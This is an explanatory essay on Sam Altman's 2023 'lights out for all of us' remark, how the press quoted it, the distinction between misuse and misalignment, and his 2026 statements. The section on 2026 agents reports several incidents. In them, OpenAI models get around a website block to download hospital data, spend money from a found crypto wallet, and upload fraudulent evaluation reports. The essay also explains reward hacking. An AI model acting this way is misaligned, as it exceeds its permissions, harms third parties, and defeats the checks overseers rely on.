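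Altman made the same case to Fridman, adding that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also helps companies build more capable ones. But he conceded that OpenAI had not yet found a way to align "a super powerful system", though human feedback worked at the current scale. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase, which implies that the two can advance at different rates.

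A commenter on the LessWrong transcript accepted much of this but rejected the conclusion. The commenter argued that what matters is how safe an AI system is at a given level of capability, and that weak systems were never going to kill anyone. Hurrying towards strong systems is unnecessary if they will understand that they shouldn't kill people, and only brings the danger closer if they won't. Faster progress would help if AI could already kill people and became less dangerous as it got smarter, but the commenter saw no sign of that in 2023.

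Suppose two companies build equally powerful systems, one in 2027 and the other in 2030. In 2027, the first company has the safer model only in the sense that the second has no such model yet. The first company's speed counts in favor of safety only if it also learned something that makes a model that powerful more trustworthy.

The thread then split over what alignment researchers should do about the overlap. One side wanted them to avoid work that also makes AI more capable, because human feedback had made ChatGPT arrive sooner and billions of dollars had followed. The other side replied that almost any fix for a real fault makes a product more valuable. For example, a chatbot that stops inventing facts is both safer and easier to sell. One rough estimate in the thread was that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored such side effects, they would speed up overall progress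 by less than 1%. On that estimate, Altman was right that safety and capabilities work overlap, and the overlap does little harm, but it isn't a reason to advance capabilities for the sake of safety.

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a less obvious risk, the "dangerous valley", in which partial alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to release while it remains unsafe for everyone else. The developer might not have released a model that was plainly hard to control. The paper also warns that some alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards, or gives people a false sense of security.

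## The "lights out for all of us" answer and how it has been quoted

Altman gave his best-known answer to an audience member who asked for his best and worst cases for AI or, "more pointedly", what he would and would not like to see.

In the machine transcript from hello-ai-forum, Altman spent roughly 170 words on the best case and about 20 on the bad one. He could "sort of imagine" people using AI to discover more in a year than humanity had in 70,000. He could also picture probes exploring the whole universe, "unbelievable abundance", and systems that would help people resolve deadlocks and live their best lives. He thought the good case was so good that "you sound like a really crazy person" if you start talking about it.

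Altman then said that the bad case, which he thought it important to mention, was "lights out for all of us". He immediately added that in the short term he worried more about "an accidental misuse case" in which "someone gets a super powerful", but he broke off and never said what this person would get or do with it. He said he did not mean an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil", and that traditional AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like. He said he could see the accidental misuse case "clearly" and called it "super bad".

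He concluded from this that it was impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work, and he wanted to see "much much more" of it. He also thought the problem was subtler than most people believe, which led him to claim that capabilities and alignment are almost the same thing.

Altman did not say what "lights out" would involve. The natural reading is that everyone dies, though the words could also describe a world in which people survive but no longer control anything. The more serious gap is that he gave no probability, so someone who puts the chance at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in two could both have given his answer. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, reported that Paul Christiano gave those odds for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. Such a number is only a rough guess,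 but it is specific enough for people to dispute.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that comes from what people do with an AI system. It can be deliberate, as when someone writes scam emails with a chatbot, or accidental, as when a company puts a chatbot in charge of a chemical plant without understanding its limits. The second example is presumably closer to what Altman meant. Misalignment is harm that comes from an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and it can happen even when everyone using the system is careful and means well.

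Misuse and misalignment call for different precautions. A developer can reduce misuse by choosing its customers, blocking dangerous requests and watching for abuse. These measures do much less against misalignment, which can cause harm during training or testing, before the developer has any customers.

Some disasters would involve both misuse and misalignment. A commenter on the LessWrong transcript gave the example of a model that someone steals from OpenAI and runs recklessly. OpenAI could fairly call this misuse, since thieves and careless operators caused it. But if the model pursued aims that nobody had given it, misalignment would have turned the theft into a catastrophe for humanity. Better security would have prevented the disaster, and better alignment might have too. Altman could therefore have been worrying about some of the same events as his critics under a different name, but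 we can't tell because he didn't finish his sentence.

### The remark about safety thinkers

The same commenter found Altman's remark about safety thinkers "dismissive and annoying". Altman had implied that people who expect an AI to behave badly are revealing how they would behave themselves. The commenter thought the remark was effective rhetoric but very weak evidence about AI, and that it misdescribed people's worries. Another reader asked who actually thinks of the models as human, and suspected Altman of inventing an opponent.

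The usual argument for misalignment starts with how models are trained and doesn't require an AI to wake up or turn evil. Developers train a model by rewarding answers that score well. If undetected cheating also scores well, training makes cheating more likely, even though nobody wanted that. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat and hide them better. Safety researchers worry about what happens when such a system becomes too powerful for people to correct.

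Altman already knew the argument in 2023, because he had made a version of it himself. He wrote on his blog in February 2015 that a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being the evil kind from science fiction, and that it would more probably be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. In the interview, he may have been thinking of particular people who do reason from human behavior, but he named nobody.

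The commenter conceded that such people exist, that some of what people on the forum say about AI sounds silly, and that some of it comes from analogies to humans. The commenter also saw perhaps a 50% chance that worries about alignment are "totally overblown", and agreed with Altman that misuse would cause more of the harm in the short term.

But the commenter thought the short term might be quite short, and doubted that ordinary people are short-sighted enough to consider the harm from misuse comparable to, say, a 3% risk of death within ten years. In a world of eight billion people, a 3% chance that everyone dies means 240 million expected deaths. Nobody in 2023 expected chatbot scams to do nearly that much damage. Altman's ranking of the dangers could therefore be right for the next few years and still be a poor guide to where to put the effort.

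The commenter was more frustrated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk known for his confident pessimism, but more worried about Altman, because if Altman is wrong, humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Misuse was a sensible short-term worry in January 2023. ChatGPT could only produce text, so a person had to use that text before it could cause much harm.

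By 2026 OpenAI's models were working as agents that carried out long tasks by themselves, and some of the harm no longer depended on a user. OpenAI set up a public page for such cases after its models broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by 16 October, all examples of misalignment. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

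In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an internal model got around a government website's block on its request and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical appears several times in its written reasoning, but it went ahead. In another case, on 26 June, a model found publicly available details of a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a test. Its reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

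SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history. A day after their report came out, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

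Altman was right in that none of these models woke up and decided to be evil, but no user had asked them to break rules either. They went past limits that got in the way of ordinary tasks, which is much closer to what the safety thinkers had been describing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that training is the cause. A scoring program that doesn't detect the cheating "pays out anyway", so the cheating becomes more likely next time. In the hospital case, the AI grader did mark some of the responses correct. In the most recent of the 19 incidents, on 6 October, an AI grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

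This fits the term misalignment, because the models took steps that their developers had not authorized and would not have wanted. One could defend Altman's prediction by calling it accidental misuse by OpenAI, whose carelessness certainly contributed. The company had let models reach the live internet during training and testing, and it has since stopped doing so.

The incidents show that Altman's "short term" lasted about three years, after which misuse could no longer be the only practical worry. OpenAI seems to agree. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, when the company published six of the reports on 16 September, it said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". The incidents don't show that misalignment now does more harm than misuse.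 OpenAI's page lists only misalignment, so it can't be used to compare the two, and the damage in the incidents was modest.

### The quotation in the press

Loizos published the second of her TechCrunch articles on 17 January 2023. Eight days later Business Insider put "lights out for all of us" in a headline.

*The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot says the worst-case scenario* (Jackson, 2023) summarizes the answer fairly well. It includes the abundance, the bad case, the worry about accidental misuse and the call for more safety work. It leaves out the knowledge of 70,000 years and the space probes, which are minor omissions. But it also ends the sentence about misuse with a period where Altman broke off, and omits both the AI that wakes up and his criticism of the safety thinkers who worry most about the outcome in the headline.

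Fortune's version the next day was much shorter. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, quoted Altman as saying, "I think the worst case is lights-out for all of us," and credited the reporting to a colleague, Jeremy Kahn. Altman had said "the bad case". The audience member had asked about a worst case, but the two phrases differ slightly in meaning. Almost any powerful technology has a terrible worst case, which can be very remote. "The bad case", set against "the good case", sounds more like one of two ways things might go.

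Fortune's article also left out Altman's worry about misuse and his call for safety work, and it introduced the quotation with the claim that he considered AI's future "a toss-up". That phrase suggests even odds, which nothing in his answer supports.

PC Gamer made a different mistake by merging two of Altman's adjacent sentences. Its headline, *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'*, makes misuse the cause of the catastrophe. Altman may believe that, but he said misuse worried him more in the short term and gave no cause for the bad case. PC Gamer also fairly criticizes him for speaking about AI's future "in the vaguest way possible", and that vagueness probably helps explain the headline.

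Later versions corrected some errors and added others. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) included the line in a list of Altman's biggest worries, this time with "the bad case" and the sentence about misuse. In July, an updated version of Business Insider's January article, *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot ChatGPT* (2023), said that Loizos had asked the question, whereas the original had said only that Altman "was asked".

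### What Altman said in 2015 and May 2023

People who want to show that Altman takes the danger seriously can quote other remarks. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Fortune describes this as at least partially a joke. Taken literally, it is a far stronger claim than the one he made to the StrictlyVC audience, because it means doom is more likely than not. He was serious in the blog post from the same year, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

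On 30 May 2023, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* that many other technologists and computer scientists also signed it.

The signed statement is better evidence than the interview that Altman publicly accepts a risk of extinction, because it uses the word "extinction" and he had time to think before signing it. Like the interview, it gives no probability and no account of how extinction would happen. Quoting only "lights out for all of us" omits the order of priorities Altman gave in the interview, where he named the catastrophe and then immediately said that something else worried him more for now.

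### Warning, promotion or admission

Many journalists took Altman at his word. In a CNN profile, *Sam Altman warns AI could kill us all*, Kelly writes that Altman thinks the technology behind ChatGPT could end human civilization, and describes his appearance before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 as an urgent plea for regulation. Altman encouraged this reading. Business Insider quotes him telling Lex Fridman that it would be "crazy not to be a little bit afraid". In June 2023 he told an Indian media executive that he lost the most sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT might already have been "something really bad".

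Others think that such talk sells AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argued in spring 2023 that dangerous godlike AI is "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. The institute was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, not to Altman's interview. But its argument fits the interview too, because Altman was speaking to investors while OpenAI was raising billions, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful.

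The argument fits the answer itself less well. Altman spoke of the bad case only when someone asked, dealt with it in a few seconds, and told people the same evening to expect less from GPT-4. He had also been giving such warnings since early 2015, before OpenAI existed. If any part of the answer was a sales pitch, it was more likely the 170 words about abundance.

The investor Ian Hogarth used the quotation to show that developers know what they are risking. His April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, reproduced by Today in the Markets, repeated Altman's sentence about the bad case almost word for word but left out the concern about misuse that followed. Hogarth put it next to a 2011 remark by Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, that AI was the "number one risk for this century". He wrote that the risks had been clear to the founders "from the outset".

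Legg's remark supports that claim. Altman's doesn't, because he made it more than seven years after OpenAI's founding. Either of his 2015 statements would have been better evidence. Hogarth's broader point still holds. He asked why companies would race to build something they believe could be catastrophic. Based on his conversations with industry leaders, he answered that they think success would be hugely good for humanity, have persuaded themselves that the result will be better if their own organization is in control, and want a place in history. Hogarth is something of an insider, with investments in more than 50 AI startups, including Anthropic.

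Hogarth's use of the line only works if Altman meant it, so it conflicts with the view that the warnings are just marketing. A person can, however, believe a warning and also profit from giving it. The 2015 statements make it hard to believe that Altman invented the danger to raise money for OpenAI, but they don't explain why he kept bringing it up once he had something to sell.

### Altman in autumn 2026

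In September 2026 Altman was much more definite about the bad case. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports an X post in which he said AI progress could go very badly in two ways. Humans could lose control of AI, which he called "unacceptable", or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. If they used that power to force their worldview on everyone else, he wrote, the results could be "extremely dystopian". He said avoiding both outcomes would require a "narrow middle path".

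Altman had already raised the worry about power when he told Loizos he wanted several AGIs so that nobody would get too powerful. The worry about loss of control is the larger change, because in 2023 he mentioned an AI acting against people only to say that this was not what he meant. He also wanted safety and alignment techniques to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities".

Three weeks later he told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He would not give up those gains for a guarantee against hacks, scams and other misuse, and he expected the good that people do with AI to far outweigh the harm. But he would not accept the gravest dangers, including a serious loss of control.

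This nearly reverses his emphasis in 2023, when he treated misuse as the nearer worry and called it "super bad". The two positions are compatible if he was thinking of smaller misuse here, such as scams, and in 2023 of someone getting hold of a "super powerful" system. But using AI to make a biological weapon is a difficult case between the two, because it is misuse that few people would count among the bad things worth accepting.

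In the same interview, Altman contrasted his view of regulation with Anthropic's. He said he could understand the view that a single lab should control something this dangerous and distribute the benefits, but called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules the company had proposed would apply only to the most advanced models.
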